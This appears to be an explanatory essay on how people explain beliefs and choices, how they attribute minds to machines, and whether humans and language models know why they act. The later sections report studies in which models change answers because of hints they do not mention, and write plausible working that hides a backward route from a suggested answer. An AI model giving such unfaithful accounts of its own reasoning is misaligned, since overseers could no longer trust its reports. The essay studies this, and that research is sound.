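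People might also recognise only one kind of belief and think that loyalty distorts it. Vesga and colleagues reply that many people consider loyalty a good reason to believe something. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people demanded less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs than for morally risky ones, and sometimes treated a belief's moral value as a justification in itself. Vesga and colleagues allow that the two kinds of belief they distinguish may be ends of a continuum.

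If people do make this distinction, it should affect what they accept as an explanation. "Because he is loyal" would explain Adam's belief by its purpose, much as a goal explains an action, and would not debunk it the way "because of the virus" debunks a fear of sunlight. This is an inference, since none of the three studies asked anyone to explain a belief. A belief's truth can still matter to other people, whatever purpose the belief serves. If Tom reports his neighbour to the police out of loyalty to his son, it matters a great deal to her whether he is right.

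### Why the other side disagrees

Suppose that Ruth, who lives across the road, insists that the neighbour is honest. People tend to think that they simply see things as they are, which psychologists call *naive realism*. They therefore expect anyone with the same information to agree with them, so Tom is likely to conclude that Ruth is uninformed or biased. People also tend to see bias in others but not in themselves (the *bias blind spot*). Cusimano and Lombrozo cite research in which people acknowledged past biases but denied that their current beliefs were biased, as Jones's constraint would predict. In their own study, however, the blind spot disappeared when the bias was moral.

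People also explain their own religious belief differently from other people's. According to American Scientist, Michael Shermer and Frank Sulloway surveyed more than 1,700 members of the Skeptics Society in 1998, then polled 10,000 randomly chosen Americans. According to Beliefnet's *Who believes in God and why* (2006), people most often explained their own belief by the good design of the universe and their experience of God. When they explained other people's belief, they most often cited comfort and upbringing, and only 6% mentioned design. If the respondents are typical believers, they must be wrong about themselves or about each other, and the survey can't show which. Some may also have taken "why do you believe?" as a request to defend their belief rather than to say where it came from.

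Scientists do this too. Jones describes a study in which the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed biochemists on both sides of a dispute. The biochemists attributed the view they thought correct to experimental evidence, and the other side's errors to dogmatism, strong personalities or too much investment in a theory. Similarly, a reviewer complained that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould attributed an earlier geologist's mistakes to cultural prejudice, but his own colleagues' conclusions to the fossils. Jones defends Gould by arguing that he could not have attributed his own beliefs to prejudice and still held them. But Gould could have asked whether prejudice had influenced his colleagues as well, and been a little less confident in their conclusions.

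People who are not involved in a dispute have more explanations to choose from. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked 605 Americans to rate 30 possible causes of a real dispute about dark matter, marijuana or rising sea levels. The causes fell into three groups: the scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the complexity of the subject, which explains a disagreement without blaming anyone. In a second study, they found that people's ratings depended more on their attitudes, such as political views and trust in science, than on their knowledge and skills. They also describe a German study in which people blamed researchers' motives more often when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university.

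It can be reasonable to explain a disagreement by the other side's bias if there is evidence of bias besides the disagreement itself. The German participants had some, because they knew who employed the scientists. If Tom's only evidence that Ruth is biased is that she disagrees with him, he is assuming that he is right. But suppose Ruth is an old friend of the neighbour and would vouch for her with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the neighbour was a thief. Then Tom learns nothing about the neighbour's honesty from Ruth's word. If Ruth would vouch for an honest friend with a probability of 0.9 but a dishonest one with a probability of only 0.3, her word should triple the odds that the neighbour is honest, despite the friendship.

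If Ruth is completely biased, her word is worthless as evidence, but what she said could still be true. When Tom learns of the friendship, he can go back to being as suspicious as he was before she spoke, but he has no reason to become more suspicious. People in his position may still end up more confident than they were at the start. In Plunkett and colleagues' third experiment, participants said they would become more confident in their own belief if they learned that the opposite belief was linked to something abnormal.

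Ruth's friendship would matter much less if she produced a receipt for the bicycle in the hall. Tom could check it with the shop, and it would be equally good evidence from a stranger. He should also ask himself whether he would have suspected the neighbour anyway, for his son's sake. If Jones is right, Tom cannot conclude that he would have without starting to doubt that the neighbour is a thief.

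## Do people explain machines as they explain people, and are they right to?

People often explain machines as they explain people, by citing beliefs and reasons, but they disagree about whether machines have either. When a satnav tells a driver to take an exit she has just passed, she may say that it thinks the car is further back. This explains the instruction and helps her guess the next one, whether or not she means that the satnav has thoughts.

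### The same tools for robots

Malle's account of how people explain each other's behavior applies to robots unchanged. Someone explaining why a robot watered a plant has the same choices as someone explaining why a person did, including whether to add "it thought". De Graaf and Malle (2019) studied these choices in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* by analysing explanations people gave in their own words. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite this work as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans. People could still use some tools more often for one than for the other.

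Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 studies of whether and how people attribute mental states to robots in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*. Plenty of research shows that people do this, but researchers have described and measured it in very different ways. Some call it mind perception, and others anthropomorphism or taking the intentional stance. Some put words like "wants" in quotation marks when they write about robots. Two studies that seem to disagree may therefore have measured different things. Thellman and colleagues point out that many people would say a robot lawnmower wants to avoid the trees, but would not say it has a mind or desires.

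People can also credit a machine with mental abilities it lacks. In an online experiment that Thellman and de Graaf describe, 155 participants watched someone try to trick a humanoid robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot was looking the other way. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf think that robots act mainly on information about the objects around them and cannot really represent what others are thinking. If so, these participants overestimated what the robot could do.

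Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot when negotiating over resources. The attribution may have made them wary, but suspicious people may also be more likely to notice deception and to reject unfair offers.

### Fourteen driving scenes

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked 54 people in the United States to explain what a blue car did in short animations of traffic seen from above. Each person saw seven of the 14 scenes. In one scene, the car slows down at a corner where a building blocks the view, turns right, and stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

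Participants learned where the car was going and then responded to four prompts. For one, they only had to describe what the car did. For the others, they had to explain why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal (the *teleological* prompt), explain how things in the scene had influenced it (the *mechanistic* prompt), and suggest changes to the scene that would make it act differently (the *counterfactual* prompt). Half of the participants read throughout that it was a "self-driving car", and the other half read only that it was a "car".

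This produced 986 explanations, not counting the descriptions. Another 382 people rated samples of them on five-point scales, and each explanation received five to seven ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation was into a single quality score. The raters also scored how well each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, and how much it was about the car's goals, desires or intentions.

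Responses to the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored higher for quality than responses to the counterfactual prompt, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10. These differences are reliable but small. For trust, both coefficients were 0.04, and the teleological coefficient was not reliably different from zero. Explanation length does not account for the result. Longer explanations tended to get better ratings, but the counterfactual responses were the longest on average.

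The ratings depended less on the prompt than on what people wrote. For the scene at the corner, one response to the teleological prompt said the car was obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe, and scored 4.8. Another said the car just followed the directions, and scored 2.06. Across all the explanations, regardless of prompt, the best predictor of both quality and trust ratings was how much raters thought an explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. However, the same people gave all the ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it more highly on everything.

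The comparison was also rather unfair to counterfactual explanations. Participants given the counterfactual prompt were not asked why the car did anything, yet raters judged their responses as explanations of its behaviour. The prompt also discouraged people from mentioning purposes, as Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge. "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" identifies a cause. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" is also counterfactual and makes the purpose obvious, but it does not answer the prompt because it changes the car's action rather than the scene.

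This may be why counterfactual explanations did better in earlier studies. In one study, by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, an algorithm judged whether people had drunk too much to drive. Participants were more satisfied when told that someone would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol than when told that five units had put them over it. The algorithm applied a simple rule, so participants had little reason to wonder what it was trying to do.

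Calling the car "self-driving" made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations or to how much they seemed to be about goals. For each measure, the data were about 50 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. But the label varied only for the 54 people who wrote the explanations. Everyone who rated them answered questions about a "self-driving car". The experiment therefore shows that people write about purposes as readily for a self-driving car as for an ordinary one, but it did not test whether listeners find purposes equally convincing for both.

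People may also have meant different things by the same words. "The blue car waited to let them cross" could be about the driver of an ordinary car. If the car is self-driving, the sentence could mean that the car had an intention, or that its engineers designed it to stop for pedestrians, just as a corkscrew has a sharp tip in order to pierce the cork. But people clearly find it natural to talk this way, since 38% of responses included phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to" even when the prompt asked only for a description of what the car did.

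### Machine, tool or companion

People's beliefs about a machine can depend on how someone presents it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They made three videos of under five minutes, each based on one of Dennett's stances. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and described their uses. The third presented them as companions that have intentions.

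In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The ratings fell into three groups, which Chen and colleagues loosely called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Capacities | After the companion video | Other three groups |
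|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these ratings. Some participants may have guessed which answers the makers of the companion video wanted. But participants did not raise every rating, since hardly anyone credited language models with physiological capacities.

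In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen overall, from 5.58 to 5.22, although language models had improved in the meantime.

These participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this hardly depended on which video they had watched. So the companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to language models without making them rely on Theta more. The machine video made people somewhat more careful. Those viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all four groups.

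Using Theta also seemed to weaken the companion video's effect. People who rated the cognitive capacities right after watching that video gave an average rating of 5.83, while those who first answered the questions with Theta gave 5.41. The Theta group had just seen several answers that made no sense, which may matter more than using a language model as such.

### Is "it thinks" just a manner of speaking?

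People in the second experiment gave language models an average rating of only about 2.2 out of 7 on five of the capacities: thoughts, beliefs, intentions, free will and self-awareness. Most people therefore seem reluctant to say, when asked directly, that language models have the mental states that reason explanations cite. Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to explain what a language model had done, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same people would mention beliefs in an explanation. If they did, they probably would not mean it literally.

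There are several things they could mean instead. Suppose that four people in the car all say that the satnav thinks they are further back:

- A small child means it literally and believes that the satnav has thoughts.
- An engineer means that the satnav's estimate of the car's position is out of date.
- An uncle has been telling the child a story about a grumpy navigator who lives in the dashboard, and means that this is true in the story.
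- The driver has no opinion about whether satnavs can think. She assumes that this one does, because the assumption helps her predict what it will tell her next.

All four may make the same prediction, so we can't tell from it what any of them believes. To take Dennett's intentional stance, a person needs to do only what the driver does. She is like a mathematician who assumes a statement is true to see what follows from it, without yet believing it.

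This helps clarify the common claim that people can attribute beliefs to machines without thinking that machines really have any. The claim is correct if "attribute" means to say or assume, as in the driver's case. But if it means to believe that the machine has a belief, the claim makes no sense, because someone who believes that the satnav thinks the car is further back already believes that the satnav thinks.

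To learn which of these attitudes people have, researchers could ask them what else they expect of the machine. The engineer would happily replace "thinks" with a remark about the position estimate. The child would feel that this left something out, and might expect the satnav to be embarrassed by its mistake. People who literally believe that a machine thinks may expect it to have abilities it lacks. The participants who thought Pepper had noticed the trick may have made this mistake, although the experiment did not test whether they believed the robot had a mind.

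### Sixteen answers and one number

Even the driver's assumption is only useful if it leads to good predictions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether assuming that language models have beliefs does this. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case involved something that was either true or false:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given some medical and personal information
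- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly eliminating them
- whether one of two conditions in a social science experiment produced a higher average result than the other

For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. In three, they asked how likely the statement was, as a number, as a rating and as a choice between ranges. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of these specified when to act, in three equivalent ways. For example, they told the model in one prompt to act if the probability was above a third, and in another that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, they offered it a bet that would win two points if the statement was true and lose one if it was false. Anyone who wants the best average result should act in all three when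 the probability is above a third.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers reflected a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. Each answer might reflect it imperfectly. For decisions, they used this formula:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of the belief

The values of a and b can differ between prompts, but b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. Together, a and b determine a threshold, the degree of belief at which the model is as likely to act as not.

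Suppose b is 2 and the threshold is one third, or odds of 1 to 2. A belief of 0.5 means even odds, twice the threshold odds. Because b is 2, the odds of acting are 2², or 4 to 1, so the model acts with a probability of 0.8. A belief of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, half the threshold odds, and the model acts with a probability of 0.2. If b were larger, the probability of acting would change more abruptly at the threshold.

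The formula is deliberately simple, because with complicated enough rules for interpreting it, one number could encode any set of answers, and nobody would call that number a belief. For example, its first digit could stand for the first answer, its second digit for the second, and so on.

The researchers estimated a and b from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred the belief from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the other answers. For example, they inferred the belief from the three likelihood judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, or did the reverse. They measured success by *concordance*, which is roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

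Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weak ones. Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible formula detectably improved the predictions. Smolin and Wilder also predicted decisions in a domain and with a type of instruction that they had not used to estimate the formula. These predictions were still accurate for the best models, but not for the weak ones.

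Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. People are inconsistent in this way too, and such inconsistency does not show that a model has no beliefs, because its answers may all depend on the same number even if it misapplies the stated rule. The effects of wording had largely disappeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined for this.

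So if a capable model recommends testing a patient, "it thinks she probably has kidney disease" is a useful explanation, because a listener can use it to predict roughly how the model will respond to a bet on the diagnosis or to a different rule for testing. The listener may not need to infer the belief from many answers, because for the best models, the model's stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined.

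The test covers only a small part of what people use beliefs to explain. Each case involved one yes-or-no question and one decision, so the results may not extend to a model that works on a long task and has to revise its plans. People also often mention goals when they explain each other's behavior, but the prompts usually gave the model a goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models have goals of their own.

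### What prediction leaves open

Some philosophers accept *interpretationism*, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. An interpretationist could conclude that the best models have beliefs about kidney disease, although what counts as "well enough" is open to argument.

A spreadsheet is a problem for this view. Suppose it calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and then applies whichever decision rule the user selects. One number would predict all its outputs perfectly, but few people would say that the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could reply that it has a very minimal belief, or that it has none because real believers can apply their beliefs to many kinds of questions. Language models do this much better than spreadsheets, but 16 prompts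 about the same fact don't measure how well they do it. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

Sceptics worry that fluent language makes people see a mind where there is none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this to seeing faces in clouds. In the 1960s, users credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot, with understanding. Some philosophers reply that the impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues answer that a model's accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance may only make the illusion stronger. The first answer is weak, since people also lose track in long conversations. The second is a good reason not to trust the impression, but Smolin and Wilder's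 evidence did not come from impressions of conversations.

Other objections are about what beliefs require. Mariel Goddu and colleagues argue that language models don't know anything in the human sense, because they produce language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul take a middle position, crediting the models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists of statistical connections that support useful predictions.

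Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the sceptical view by imagining a very intelligent octopus. It listens to messages between two stranded people, learns to predict the messages, and eventually impersonates one of the people. It can keep up small talk, but it fails when a good reply depends on connecting words to things it has never observed.

This example combines two claims. The first is a prediction that a system that learns only from language will eventually give bad answers, and every good answer to a new kind of question is evidence against it. The second is that such a system would not know what its words meant even if it never gave a bad answer. Good performance could not refute this second claim, but the claim depends on a theory that meaning consists in a connection to the outside world. Freire and colleagues note that on some other theories, a word's meaning depends on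 its relations to other words, which language models do learn.

The dispute also resembles the one about whether the woman's reasons caused her to leave the party. If having a belief is just being disposed to act in a certain pattern, as Ryle thought, Smolin and Wilder looked for the right thing. But if a belief is an inner state that produces behaviour, researchers also need to look inside the model. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found that the model had developed an internal representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the model's moves. This is much better evidence of an inner cause than a pattern of answers. But the model was small and specialised, and representing which squares are occupied falls far short of believing that a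 patient is ill.

Even if there is a belief behind a model's answers, it may be unclear whose belief it is. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a language model's side of a conversation as role-play. If someone told a model to play a doctor who sees kidney disease everywhere, and it played the part consistently, its 16 answers could fit together very well. A researcher using Smolin and Wilder's method would then infer the doctor's belief, but could not tell from that whether the model believed the same thing, or anything, or whether its own explanation of its answers was true.

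The belief may also belong to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. The researchers also generally predicted a model's decisions better when they inferred its belief from answers that followed the same reasoning. People change their minds as they think, too, but a person follows only one line of thought at a time. A model can be in thousands of conversations at once, and it may "think" that the patient is probably ill in some of them and probably healthy in others.

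## Do people and AI systems know why they did what they did?

Psychologists have doubted for half a century that people know why they made a choice, though people usually assume they do because they experienced making it. Researchers now have similar doubts about the explanations that language models give for their own answers, and test those explanations in much the same way.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

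Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which interviewers showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured those further to the right. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

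In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also reported influences that apparently had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read part of a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the story. But 86% of those who read the description said it made the story more moving, and students who had not read it predicted it would.

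Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by inferring what would plausibly cause them, not by observing the process behind them. The theories they use are shared with everyone around them, which would explain why outsiders who only read about an experiment predicted much the same influences as participants reported. On this view, people's explanations are right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, but only because the shared theory happens to be right.

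Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. But their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Was position a fair test?

Nobody thinks that being on the right makes stockings better, so position could not have been anyone's reason for the choice. In Malle's terms, position was at most part of the causal history of their reasons. When the interviewers asked "why?", people gave a reason, as they normally do for a deliberate act.

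Whether those answers were false depends on how position influenced the choice. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) imagines three shoppers who all say they chose the rightmost pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia did think it was the brightest, perhaps because its position made it stand out. Her belief is false, but it is why she chose the pair. Roberto chose the pair because of its position and thought of brightness only when the interviewer asked. Swati took the question as a request to justify her choice and named a quality that makes stockings good. Only Roberto is wrong about why he chose the pair. Bortolotti finds his case the most plausible account of what happened, but we can't tell his case from Sylvia's using the survey.

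*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly criticises sceptics about introspection for treating ignorance of what caused a decision process as ignorance of the process itself. Someone can be aware of making a decision without being aware of what caused the process. This defends Sylvia well, but it helps less with the Updike study, where readers claimed that a particular passage had moved them. Even if the passage had opposite effects on different readers, leaving the average unchanged, most of them could not have been right that it made the story more moving.

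Participants may also have had other true reasons. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a factor they varied may have been necessary for a response but not its most important cause. A student who named Tide because of the word "ocean" might not have done so if her mother had used another brand. They also accepted that some people may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly.

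The stocking study is also small, and *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* describes the results of a 2006 replication as mixed. Even if the original figures are right, they show that position affected the group's choices, not that it affected any particular person's. A quarter of people would have chosen the rightmost pair if position made no difference, so many of the 40% who chose it might have done so anyway.

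### Swapped faces

People can give reasons for a choice they did not make, as a group at Lund University in Sweden found. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons for the choice. On three of the occasions when he asked, he had used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

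Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, which could not have been reasons for the original choice. Other reasons fit only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the face on the card was solemn.

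Independent raters found people's explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a repeat of the experiment with 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. A computer analysis of their words also found very few differences between the two kinds of explanation.

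Similar wording does not show that people make up their reasons for real choices too, though they may. A person who remembers liking someone's eyes and a person who is improvising can both say "she has nice eyes".

### Did people really miss the swaps?

Participants who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 people in two computer experiments, one using colour photographs and the other faces. Each person saw eight swaps. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

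| Experiment | Type of choice | Swaps noticed at the time | Noticed then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Faces on cards | 13% | At most 26% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | Identifying a person | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs on a screen | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |

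In the first experiment, people later identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely picked out pairs that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, as pupils do when something is surprising. Many said they had thought that they pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap at the time, eight said they had invented reasons for the picture in front of them.

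This is strong evidence that not mentioning a swap is a poor sign of having missed it, at least when the photographs are distinctive. The evidence from faces is weaker, since people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. That figure is probably too low, because they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they *had* mentioned. Grassi and colleagues made the swaps on a computer, and a card trick may fool people more thoroughly. So some people probably do miss swaps and sincerely explain choices they never made, but fewer than the early figures suggest.

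### Weighing up a home

People are much better at explaining their own choices when they can see the possible reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices.

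The correlation between each participant's reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many participants had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had used a shortcut.

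The participants could have inferred their weights from their remembered choices, much as an observer might. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers guessed less accurately than the participants, which suggests that the participants knew something that their behaviour did not reveal.

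Earlier comparisons with observers had not resolved the debate, partly because researchers disagreed about what introspection was and how it should affect accuracy. Morris and colleagues also point out that some older studies assumed everyone weighed every attribute and added up the results. In their own study, only about 40% of participants did so.

These findings are compatible with the stocking study. Size and traffic are conspicuous and plausible reasons for choosing a home, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report such reasons accurately. But they thought this accuracy came only from shared theories, and the comparison with observers counts against that. People seem to know fairly well which considerations they weighed, but much less well what made one option look better than another.

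### What confabulation is good for

Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely gives an explanation that has no basis in relevant evidence. By this definition, the people who knowingly invented reasons for a swapped photograph were not confabulating.

Bortolotti describes two problems that arise when a person explains her choice without knowing its cause. She misunderstands why she made the choice, and she may also acquire false beliefs to support her explanation. For example, a company director hires Tim instead of Arya because of an unconscious bias. When someone asks why, she says Tim was more confident and experienced. The two candidates were equally good, so the director now has a false belief about Arya as well as about herself.

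Bortolotti thinks confabulation also has benefits. Someone who can give reasons for her choices sees herself as competent and consistent, and such people tend to persist with their goals. A stated reason also gives others something to challenge. If the director says that Tim has more experience, a colleague can check the two CVs. If she had said "I just preferred him", the conversation might have ended there.

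The evidence for these benefits is indirect, because it comes mostly from research on people with a high opinion of their own abilities, not from comparing people who confabulate with people who admit that they don't know. Bortolotti accepts that "I don't know" can also start a useful conversation, if it means that there is an answer to look for. Confabulation may also benefit one person and harm another, as when the director gets to feel like a good judge of candidates but Arya doesn't get the job.

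### Faithful and plausible

Researchers who study AI explanations distinguish *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reports what produced an output or action, from *plausibility*, how much it convinces its audience. If Roberto says he chose the stockings for their brightness, his explanation is plausible but not faithful. If he said he chose them because they were on the right, his explanation would be faithful, but most people would find it absurd.

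A language model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generated the answer, a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on what came before. Because the question and the answer are both in the conversation, the model can write a good defence of the answer, as an onlooker could. It may also be able to use traces of the computation that produced the answer, so a faithful explanation is possible. But training on human writing and on people's ratings of the model's replies encourages plausible explanations more than faithful ones.

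*Reasoning models* write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This working can affect the answer, because the model produces the answer partly from it. The chain of thought can still leave out something important.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that accurate predictions and convincing reasons are not enough to show that a model has explained a person's decision. One system could predict what someone will choose, and another could write a convincing reason for whatever the first predicted. Together they would be accurate and plausible without having identified why anyone chose anything. A model's chain of thought could even be faithful to its own computation but wrong about why the person made the decision.

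### Hints that go unmentioned

The usual test of faithfulness resembles the stocking study. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with one change, such as an added hint that a certain answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it. A model that switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them scores 25%. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers have to allow for switches that the hint did not cause.

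Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran an early test of whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 accurately explain their own answers. In one experiment, they gave the models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. One model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Normally it explained that such shots are part of football and said yes. When the examples followed the pattern and "implausible" was option A, it explained that the phrase probably came from another sport and said no.

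Reasoning models did better, but they still usually failed to mention what had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Much more capable models have since replaced both, so these figures are not a guide to current systems.

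Models could also easily use these hints without writing out any reasoning. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR found that when a clue was complicated enough that models had to reason in writing to use it, their chains of thought nearly always revealed it. A chain of thought therefore seems to be a more reliable guide to steps the model needed to write down than to influences that required no writing.

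The test has the same weakness as the stocking study, because it checks for only one influence at a time. It shows whether a model mentions the hint, but not whether the other reasons the model gives affected its answer.

### Looking inside

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

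Nisbett and Wilson would expect a person to give that explanation, since it is the standard theory of how people add. The model had learned from human text how to describe addition, and had learned separately how to add.

In another example, the researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a user's suggested answer. The model wrote out what looked like ordinary working, but internally it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to find an intermediate result that would lead to it. The written steps did help produce the final answer, so a reader who checked only whether the answer followed from them would have found nothing wrong.

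### Limited introspection

Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) artificially activated the internal pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it hardly ever reported one when none had been activated. The activation might make the model more likely to write the concept's name, but this does not easily explain how the model could report something unusual before naming the concept.

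Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called it a mistake. But if he had also activated the concept of bread beforehand, the model more often accepted the word as its own and offered a reason for it. This suggests that the model's reply depended on its earlier internal states as well as the text. It also shows that someone who can alter those states can get the model to explain a choice it did not make.

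In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) adapted the study of homes for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They trained the models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, but did not tell them the weights. The models could report the weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from shared theories about what people want in a home. Further training on accurate reports improved this ability, even for choices that the training had not covered. Like people, the models did well when the researchers listed the attributes and asked about each one.

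### Asking for a reason can change the answer

Asking a model for its reasons before it answers, so that it can't simply defend a choice it has already made, can change the choice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three small open models play Americans with various political affiliations and housing situations. The models said whether they would support, and vote for, affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. They gave only a choice, a choice followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by a choice. For each model, the researchers made 360 comparisons between the bare choices and each of the other formats.

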